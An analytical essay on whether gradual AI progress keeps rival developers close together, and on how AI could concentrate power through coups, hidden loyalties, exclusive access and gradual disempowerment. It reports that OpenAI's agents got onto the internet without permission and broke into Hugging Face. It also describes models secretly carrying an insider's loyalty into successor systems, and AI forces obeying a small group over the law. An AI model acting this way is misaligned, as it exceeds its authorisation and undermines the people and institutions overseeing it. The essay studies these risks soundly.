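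Forecasters still disagree about what to expect next. thezvi, relying mainly on Anthropic's test scores, thinks the company's acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Naam, relying mainly on OpenAI's records of the real work its agents complete, finds that those agents are falling further behind the scenario. Both can be right, because models can improve quickly on well-specified tests while agents remain unreliable at everyday research.

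## Whether gradual progress keeps rivals close together

A company whose research is speeding up gains power over its rivals only if they can't keep pace. Many people who expect gradual progress think the rivals will keep up.

### The argument that continuity spreads power

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a view he had often heard from people who cited Paul Christiano. The view holds that large jumps in technology are rare, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, with many firms and countries buying or stealing one another's improvements. The leader would always face rivals with only slightly weaker systems, and they could form a coalition. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate,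 says that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could "fight back somewhat effectively".

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that rivals stay close together. Progress would still be gradual if one company raised the record for AI capability by 1% every week while all its rivals stayed three years behind. To conclude that rivals will stay close, one must also assume that ideas, staff and models spread quickly from the leader to everyone else.

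### How close the leading companies are

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

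The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company can hold the record for longer by breaking its own. On Epoch AI's scores, four successive OpenAI models held the record among public models from December 2025 until at least early June 2026.

| Date | Best public model | Best from another company | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3 |
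| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 |

At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, the largest of these gaps is about four months of progress and the smallest is about a week. All are well within the margin of error, since GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 could be anything from 158 to 170. By September, a different index from Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta third among companies.

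### Open models and China

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a rough guide to how fast abilities spread beyond the leading companies.

| Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
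| Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The cyber gap reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is near the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the overall gap for open models at about three months, so the gap may have widened slightly.

These lags are imprecise. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points on its index, but the frontier rises about 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points takes about seven months. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in November 2025. The lag would be about ten months if GLM-5.2's true score were at the bottom of its confidence interval, and less than two months if it were at the top.

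In mid-2026, China as a whole trailed the frontier by close to its long-run average. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The rapid changes of leader among companies are therefore weak evidence about the balance between states.

Ideas and models have spread quickly so far, as the gradualist argument requires. But most of this evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research and no developer was progressing several times as fast as the rest.

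### Why a lead of a few months could become worth more

For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it tried to.

Kokotajlo compared countries by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 91% for a 400-point advantage. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world, which would have given them a 15% chance of victory. He also claimed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough for that advantage in the industrial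 era, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times as fast.

This could happen without any jump. Suppose the leader's AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the rival's can complete 8-hour tasks, and both figures double every four months, so the rival is four months behind. The leader's progress then becomes ten times as fast, while the rival's stays the same. Over the next four months, the leader's task length doubles ten times, to 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The rival's doubles once, to 16 hours, so the leader's task length goes from twice the rival's to 1,024 times the rival's.

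If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it is still four months behind, and the ratio stays at about 1,000. More generally, if the rival passes through each stage *L* months after the leader, *s* is the speed of progress relative to today and *D* is today's doubling time, the ratio between them is:

2^(*L* × *s*/*D*)

With a doubling time of four months, the ratio depends heavily on both the length of the lead and the acceleration.

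| Lead time | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Four months | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 11 | About 185,000 |

At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, even a seven-month lead gives a fairly modest ratio of task lengths. And a system that can handle projects a thousand times as long doesn't make its owner a thousand times as powerful.

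### The flaw Kokotajlo found in his own argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his earlier argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project that is 300 ideas ahead of a rival has a three-year lead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year. If public research speeds up and the rival starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months.

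He compares two developers who keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research that its rivals can also use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

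The worked example assumed that only the leader accelerated during the first four months. If both developers had become ten times as fast on the same day, the ratio between them would have stayed at 2 and the lead would have shrunk from four months to 12 days. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on who benefits from faster progress. METR thinks Anthropic's own models caused most of its acceleration, but Anthropic sells many of its models, so other developers get some of the same help.

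Kokotajlo concluded that distributed progress works strongly against a decisive advantage, but he still thought a company would probably have a large enough lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, the leader's growing lead in ideas matters more than its constant lead in time, and much of the original argument still holds.

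### What the historical cases show

Kokotajlo's evidence for the value of a 30-year lead comes mainly from warfare and colonialism. He says iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 so obsolete by 1860 that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones together. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted.

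The example of the great powers supports both sides. Industrial technology concentrated power in a handful of countries, but those countries stayed close enough to keep one another in check. Kokotajlo attributes this to the inability of entire economies to keep secrets for decades. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise abroad. A single AI project would have less to hide, and for a much shorter time. Kokotajlo admits he is no historian, and his comparisons show how much a 30-year lead would have helped a country but don't show how easily it could have gained one.

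The Spanish conquests in the Americas suggest that a smaller lead can sometimes be enough, but they are poor evidence about how large a purely technological lead must be. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's review, one participant observes that the conquistadors had only a relatively small technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. But tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought on his side, and smallpox had weakened the city. His success owed as much to divisions among his opponents as to steel and gunpowder.

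The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo uses this case to show that stealing a rival's secrets doesn't close a gap immediately.

The American nuclear monopoly also shows how hard it can be to turn a technical lead into control. The United States had few bombs at first, and Soviet forces held eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while the monopoly lasted. Since a decisive strategic advantage depends on what its holder could do, American restraint doesn't prove that the United States lacked one. The small stockpile is better evidence, because the United States had the bomb years before it had enough bombs to dominate the world.

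### The September 2026 paper

More than 20 researchers made a newer version of the case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026).

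One argument is that checks on power, both within and between states and companies, fail once one actor becomes far better than the rest at planning and at carrying out its plans. After an intelligence explosion, a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack the leader first, so even the prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous.

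Chan and colleagues also estimate that if AI systems did all AI research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. This assumes that returns to research stay at the levels found in three areas of AI and that nothing else slows progress.

This acceleration is more gradual than the one in the worked example. If the pace rises by the same percentage every month until it reaches tenfold after 18 months, and a rival follows four months behind, the ratio between them is then about 230, not 1,024. The leader is ahead by about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Such a lead might not have decided much a decade ago. Whether it would with superhuman AI depends on what the extra progress makes possible, which the growth model doesn't predict.

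Chan and colleagues list several reasons why a lead might not become decisive. AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give others more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. Abilities could also spread to rivals, or help defenders more than attackers.

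### How rivals can close the gap

Software is easier to steal than a nuclear programme. A spy who copies a model's parameters gets the finished product, and anyone with enough computers can run it. One theft could therefore wipe out a lead in a day. But stolen models would go out of date sooner if AI progressed faster. At ten times today's pace, a month-old copy would be as far behind as a ten-month-old copy is now.

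Kokotajlo expected successful spying to become only a little more common, because people and their institutions would still work at much the same speed. He said he wasn't particularly confident, since AI could make spying either easier or harder. There is now some evidence that AI can speed up theft. In the July 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into the company Hugging Face to obtain private information.

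Rivals can also imitate a leader legally by hiring its staff, reading what it publishes and studying its products. Some train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, although the stronger model's owner may forbid it. Catching up can also take much less compute than leading. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

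A state or company without a strong model of its own can buy access to someone else's, so the benefits of AI spread much more widely than the ability to build it. But buying access gives the customer little protection against the seller, who can withhold the best model or cut off access during a dispute.

Physical production gives rivals more time. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to build once AI has designed it. A rival that finishes the design four months after the leader and builds at the same speed will have the weapon four months after the leader does. The leader then has four months to win before its opponent has the same weapon. The gap could be longer if the leader also has much better factories.

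Cyberattacks involve no such delay, and even a trailing model can do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Wide access to such models may make it harder for one state to dominate the rest, but it also gives many more people the means to cause harm.

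### Secrecy

Most ways of catching up depend on knowing what the leader has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on "internal deployment", which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. If those systems can automate AI research, the leading company is best placed to extend its lead.

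Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to release less. Selling its best model lets a company's competitors use and study it, and takes up computers that the company could use for its own research. Some models might never be released, and economic and political power could then build up without governments noticing.

Kokotajlo predicted something similar in 2019. He imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in a takeoff, still using public research while hoarding their own discoveries. He thought investors or governments could fund this for about five years, and pointed out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Secrecy is far more expensive now. Chan and colleagues note that frontier companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A company that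 gave up its customers would need an extremely patient investor or a government to replace that revenue.

A developer gives up less by restricting access to a model than by keeping it entirely secret. In spring 2026 Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The partners used their early access for defence, but an attacker with the same head start could have exploited the flaws before everyone else knew about them.

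Secrecy also makes the measured gaps less reliable. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release, the lag in public data is four months, but the real lead is seven unless the rival was also holding a model back. If progress were ten times faster than today, the three hidden months would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace.

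### Computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on its present computing power, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. A rival with an identical model but a third of the computing power could run only a third as many copies, so having the same model wouldn't be enough to match the leader's research output.

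Computing power may therefore be a more lasting source of advantage than ideas. A spy can steal ideas by copying files, but a competitor that wants to catch up in computing power must buy chips, build data centres and find enough electricity. So far, though, more computing power hasn't always produced a better model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored 3 points higher.

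Governments can change the distribution of computing power by restricting chip exports or taking control of data centres, and they can also change it by accident or through favouritism. Chan and colleagues support limits on automated AI research but warn that badly designed ones could let a government slow down every company except the one it prefers.

Christiano, whose work people cite to argue that gradual progress keeps rivals close together, told Kokotajlo that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He said this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. If the American government merged the country's leading AI companies, it would combine their computers and unpublished research. Its lead over China would start at about seven months, even if no company had been more than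 a few weeks ahead of its nearest American rival.

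## How power can concentrate without a jump in capability

Even if several countries had equally good AI, each government could still escape the control of its own citizens. Rival states limit what a ruler can do abroad, but the limits at home come largely from people whose cooperation the ruler needs, such as soldiers who might refuse an order, officials who might leak it and workers who might strike. As AI takes over their work, these domestic limits could weaken even if each new system is only slightly better than the last.

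### Deliberate or emergent, sudden or gradual

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, suggests sorting the possibilities into four cases. Someone may deliberately try to concentrate power, or power may become concentrated without anyone planning it, which she calls "emergent". Either kind can happen suddenly or gradually.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
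|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A small group uses AI-controlled forces to seize a government in a day | Politicians dismantle the checks on their power over ten years |
| Emergent | Companies race to release highly persuasive AI, and within months most people can't judge what is true | Employers and governments slowly stop needing people's work |

The columns show how quickly power changes hands, not how quickly AI improves. A coup could take a single day after decades of steady progress in military robots.

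Hadshar thinks intent matters more than speed, but she has doubts about the scheme. She expects most real cases to mix planning with unplanned pressures. When a reader objected that anything that survives for long must seek power in some sense, she admitted her idea of emergent dynamics was "woolly". She also separates cases where people end up with the power from cases where AI systems do, though she doesn't think it obvious that people would be better. Most people could also lose their power without anyone concentrating it, if many AI systems came to share it.

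Intent affects which precautions work. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that checking AI systems for hidden loyalties could help prevent a coup but would do little about a slow, unplanned loss of influence.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined the deliberate cases in a 2025 report for Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument has four steps:

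1. Anyone who wants to seize a government needs many people to help, or at least not to resist.
2. AI systems take over the work of enough soldiers and officials that the plotters need far fewer people.
3. Those systems obey one person or a small group instead of the law.
4. The group uses them to take or keep power, and nobody left in the institutions can stop it.

Power could concentrate without a jump in capability if AI systems gradually replaced people who might refuse illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 20 people carry it out, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them one at a time, the chance rises to 59%, though each replacement adds only a little.

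Real people influence one another, so one refusal may lead to many more. Copies of a single AI model are even less independent. If developers train the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy may refuse, which would make a coup harder than with human staff. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the third step. The report describes three ways a small group could gain control.

A head of state might have military and government AI systems trained to obey him or her personally. Hadshar points out that no AI company has to be ahead of the others for this to happen, since several equally advanced competitors could supply the systems. The main weakness of this plan is that the leader has to carry it out fairly openly, which gives legislators, judges, officers and the suppliers a chance to object. Their objections are less likely to succeed if the country's institutions are already in decline,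 or if AI has replaced many of the staff who would have protested.

Someone inside an AI company might give its models a **hidden loyalty**, so that they secretly serve that person's interests. If those models help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until governments depend on systems that this person controls. The plan is most likely to fail because someone discovers the loyalty. A government with several good suppliers can use one company's models to examine another's. But if one supplier is far ahead, only its own models may be capable enough to check its work, and they could be compromised too.

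A few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. But when rivals are close behind, others soon have similar systems to defend themselves with, so the group has to use its brief technical advantage to gain lasting control of an institution.

### Would armed forces allow it?

Armed forces usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, argued that this should give people time to notice the danger and test the systems. Hadshar replied that slow adoption worries her more, because a military with little experience of checking AI might suddenly have to deploy it in a hurry. The Manhattan Project took only about four or five years when its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Slow adoption at first therefore doesn't guarantee that the military will deploy AI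 carefully, but the years before the rush would still give people time to write rules.

A coup may also need only a small part of the armed forces. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours), a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. A leader with some automated units and control over the news might do the same.

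These precedents don't transfer easily to rich democracies. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A plotter who relies on AI might also hold back for fear that the systems would turn on their owner. Even a successful coup would give the plotter control of only one government, and under gradual progress other states would probably have comparable AI.

### When institutions no longer need people

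Power could also move away from most people without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people's needs for long. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence "implicit" and think we underrate it because it has always been there.

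The economic part of their argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more jobs.
2. Competition pushes companies to replace workers, and to remove human supervisors who slow decisions down.
3. Less income goes to workers, so they have less to spend and less power to strike or boycott.
4. Production follows the wishes of whoever now has the money, and companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
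5. New laws and attitudes make further replacement easier.

Some of this can begin before AI is able to do a job. If students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then have more reason to automate it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute" from "relative" disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, but their share of the economy shrinks until it hardly affects what is produced.

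A relative loss of economic power could easily go unnoticed. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output. Suppose it grows by 3% a year while total output grows by 20%, with the rest of the growth going to computing and other activities directed by AI. After 20 years, consumers would spend 80% more than they do now, but their share of output would have fallen to about 3%.

This would concentrate power if a few owners directed all that activity. But they might instead delegate so many decisions to AI that no person was really in charge. Kulveit and colleagues give special attention to the second possibility.

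The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps. Workers can lose their income without losing their votes, and a government could tax the new wealth and return it to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same companies would use their growing wealth to shape the government's decisions. That is plausible, but it depends on how strong the government is when the process begins, and they don't estimate how much lobbying would be enough.

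### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on the incentives of states and other powerful institutions. Its name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have unaccountable governments. A state that lives on oil revenue needs educated, healthy and cooperative citizens less. Drago and Laine think a state that lives on AI revenue would be in a similar position.

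Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce then threatens about 40% of revenue. If those taxes provide only 10%, the same strike threatens 5%, and the government can wait for it to end. Automated armed forces would also make the government less afraid of a revolt.

Norway is the usual counterexample, since it is rich in oil and firmly democratic. Hadshar considers two explanations. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. But it also depends on oil less than many autocracies do. She gives rough figures for oil's share of state revenue:

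| Country or region | Share of revenue from oil |
|---|---|
| Norway | 30% |
| Gulf states | 70% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 90% |

If AI eventually produces nearly all income, even well-run democracies would be far more dependent on it than Norway is on oil.

In the discussion of Hadshar's notes, one reader guessed that Norway would stay democratic and share its wealth even if natural resources made up 95% of its economy, arguing that people have less reason to fight for control once they are already rich. The reader counted Norway as the only democracy so far that was already rich before natural resources made it richer, and one case can't settle the matter. Another reader expected factions to keep fighting over identity and security even if everyone was wealthy.

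Another weakness of the comparison with oil is that governments often own their country's oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A state that depends on those companies for its revenue may serve them instead of becoming independent of everyone. Citizens would still lose influence, but to the companies rather than to the state.

### Wealth, property and legal rights

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI itself. It also warns that societies may have to settle important legal questions quickly, including who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings should have.

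A legal decision could shift a great deal of power without a coup. If the law recognised the first claim to resources in space, the first country or company to get there could gain an enormous and lasting advantage. If the law gave AI systems the right to vote, whoever could make the most copies might win elections. Both scenarios could fail because other people would have to accept the rule. Hadshar also says it isn't clear that the first to arrive in space could defend their claim.

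Hadshar describes another possibility, in which one country or company "outgrows the world". A country with a quarter of world output that grew by 20% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce 99% of world output after about 37 years. But the rest of the world would have those 37 years to adopt the same technology. If the country's output doubled every year, it would reach 99% in less than nine years. This is why Hadshar thinks the scenario depends on a large intelligence explosion, even though any steady advantage in growth would eventually produce the same result.

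### Losing track of what is happening

People can resist a loss of power only if they notice it. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might not. Companies may keep their best systems secret, events may move too fast to follow, and the AI assistants that people use to understand the news may be biased towards their makers. Some of this would be deliberate, but some could happen by accident, for instance if developers improved AI's ability to do research or fight wars sooner than its ability to explain events to the public.

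Qureshi doubts that people are so easy to mislead. She cites a study by Hugo Mercier and others which found that, despite the rise of AI, most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to persuade of falsehoods than many feared. Hadshar expects those habits to change as people come to rely on AI to filter information. She is also more worried about groups that check the powerful, such as journalists and judges, than about the general public.

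She calls this the most speculative of the main dangers and accepts that AI could leave people better informed, for example by making accurate fact-checking cheap. Even then, a government or company with far more data and computing power would probably understand events better than the people trying to supervise it.

### Objections and replies

Competition between the owners of AI might keep any of them from dominating. If many companies sell similar systems, customers can switch, and widely available AI could even reduce differences in ability between people. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition also drives companies to replace workers. Ten rival companies may charge less than a monopoly but have no more use for human labour. Qureshi also suggested, and Hadshar agreed, that the heads of a few evenly matched companies could together hold more power than a democracy should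 tolerate.

Another objection is that almost nobody wants these outcomes, including most of the people who are powerful now, so voters, courts and wealthy elites are likely to act to prevent them while they still can. Hadshar finds this somewhat persuasive. She also thinks some workers may gain bargaining power before they lose it, because manual jobs are harder to automate than office work. Electricians and builders could use that period to demand lasting protections.

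But people don't always act in their common interest, and many may not recognise the danger. Hadshar imagines voters who care more about the size of their state benefits, the threat of war or rights for AI companions than about checks on power. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems help the parties choose candidates who suit the big technology companies. The winners offer generous handouts while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She also suspects anyone who owns some capital could become so rich that they stop objecting.

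Wider ownership would make this less likely. If citizens held shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, they would have an income that didn't depend on wages or on each year's budget. But ownership would protect them less than being needed, because owners rely on the state to enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights before, sometimes within a few years.

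Hadshar expects rich countries to redistribute some of the gains, but she doubts they would do much for people abroad. One reader of her notes was more hopeful, arguing that if AI creates immense wealth, a few moderately generous owners could support everyone else at almost no cost to themselves. Others answered that this leaves most people dependent on the character of whoever rules them. They added that rulers tend to find moral reasons for what suits them, as Europeans did when slavery became profitable in the Americas.

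### Does labour really explain political rights?

All the economic arguments assume that people have rights partly because rulers need them. Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote too, and that societies may have come to value political equality for its own sake. Hadshar agreed that ideals matter but doubted they would be enough alone. Most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and AI could change what people believe. Qureshi then suggested, based on a post by the policy writer Anton Leicht, that existing values might protect people at first, but that leaders a generation later might wonder why they should still share power with people they don't need.

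History only partly supports the link between labour and rights. Enslaved workers produced much of the wealth of the Caribbean colonies and had almost no rights. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe, but serfdom declined in much of the west and later became harsher in much of the east. Being needed gives people something to bargain with, but whether they can use it depends on how well they are organised, what the law allows and how much force their rulers are willing to use.

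These cases count against the claim that useful labour is enough to secure rights, but they don't show that people could keep their rights without it. No large society has ever functioned without most of its people's work, so there is no direct precedent for people keeping or losing their rights once their work isn't needed.

### Whether society would simply slide

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička says both include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Real societies also produce opposing feedback, such as protest movements, new political coalitions and refusal to use a technology. A forecast that leaves out serious conflict is therefore unlikely to come true as written.

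His criticism has merit, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't resist. They answer that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others, as when companies use economic power to change policy. But they don't give a way to tell whether the pressure or the resistance would be stronger.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the expectation of very advanced AI might cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Such expectations make a gradual change less likely but don't make the result safer. Workers might win protections early because they expect to lose their jobs, but leaders who expect someone else to seize power might try to seize it first, a danger Hadshar also raises.

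A gradual process could also end abruptly if small disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control this way, as a process that is unintentional, spread across many actors and non-linear.

### Early signs

The evidence for all these mechanisms is mostly scenarios and historical comparisons. These can show that a chain of events is possible and where it might break, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how likely it is. Hadshar calls the routes to economic dominance quite speculative and says even experts disagree about which dynamics matter most.

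Some early signs are measurable. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat the danger as extreme only if AI helps a small group gain power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and others can no longer reverse the result. For the first condition, they point to control over the equipment on which AI runs:

- Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.
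- The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

These shares show who could restrict other people's access to AI. They are weak evidence about the other two conditions, since a company can dominate a market and still obey courts and regulators. Better signs of political danger would be armed forces using AI loyal to a particular leader, or a rapid fall in the share of government revenue that comes from ordinary workers and consumers.

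Workers have received around 60% of American output for more than a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. This share is the best long-run measure of labour's importance, but it may not give much warning of a collapse, because it could stay fairly steady until AI can replace people in most of their remaining tasks.

### How a sudden jump would change the danger

A jump in capability would strengthen some of these mechanisms much more than others.

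| Mechanism | With gradual progress and close rivals | With a sudden jump by one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Forces openly loyal to a leader | Possible with several equal suppliers | Similar, but others have less time to object |
| Hidden loyalties | Rivals' models can help to find them | Much harder for anyone else to detect |
| Exclusive access | The advantage soon fades | The advantage could be decisive |
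| Labour losing its value | Erodes influence over years or decades | Could be faster, but someone may seize power first |
| Misleading or confusing information | Has time to build up | Less time to build up, but more confusion from the speed of events |
| One economy outgrowing the rest | The technology probably spreads first | Much more plausible |

Concentrated power might also last longer after a jump. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. If progress is gradual, several states are more likely to survive, and people could still see that a free society works better than an oppressive one. Hadshar warns that even rival powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement among themselves. She doubts that any regime would last forever, but thinks a much shorter period of tyranny would be bad enough.

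Hadshar says she would worry less if change continued at its usual pace, because institutions could probably respond in time. She doesn't expect that pace to last, even without an intelligence explosion.

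## How society adapts while capabilities rise

If AI improves gradually, people should see weak versions of dangerous systems before strong ones. Whether that helps depends on how quickly governments, companies and voters respond.

### Warning time and response time

Suppose the first clear sign of a danger appears when AI can complete tasks of a certain length, and the danger becomes severe when AI can complete tasks 100 times as long. Task length must double between six and seven times to grow 100-fold. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, people have almost four years to act. At four months per doubling, they have a little over two years. If AI speeds up its own development and cuts the doubling time to two months, they have about 13 months.

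While capabilities rise, people have to notice the change, agree on a response, pass laws and build organisations that can enforce them. Building those organisations can be slow even after a law passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. The commerce secretary's power to halt dangerous models would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later.

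The table gives an example of each step. The last column shows how much time horizons would grow in the meantime if they doubled every four months.

| Step | Example | Time | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anthropic's progress speeds up after October 2025, and METR confirms it in November 2026 | 13 months | About 10 times |
| Agreeing | AI agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Congress still has no consensus on a bill in early December | Nearly 5 months so far | More than twice |
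| Legislating | The European Commission proposes the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it enters into force in August 2024 | 40 months | About 1,000 times |
| Building capacity | Most measures in the SAFE AI Act start after it becomes law | 18 months | About 23 times |

These are single examples, and the EU's law covers far more than frontier AI. Some steps can also overlap. But even the shorter delays are long compared with a four-month doubling time.

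Outsiders may need a company's permission to complete the first step, as METR did at Anthropic. Policymakers face the same obstacle, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces.

Lawmakers in the United States have been slow to agree on AI regulation. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump opposed regulation. In December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still disagreed about which ideas belonged in a bill and whether it should override state laws.

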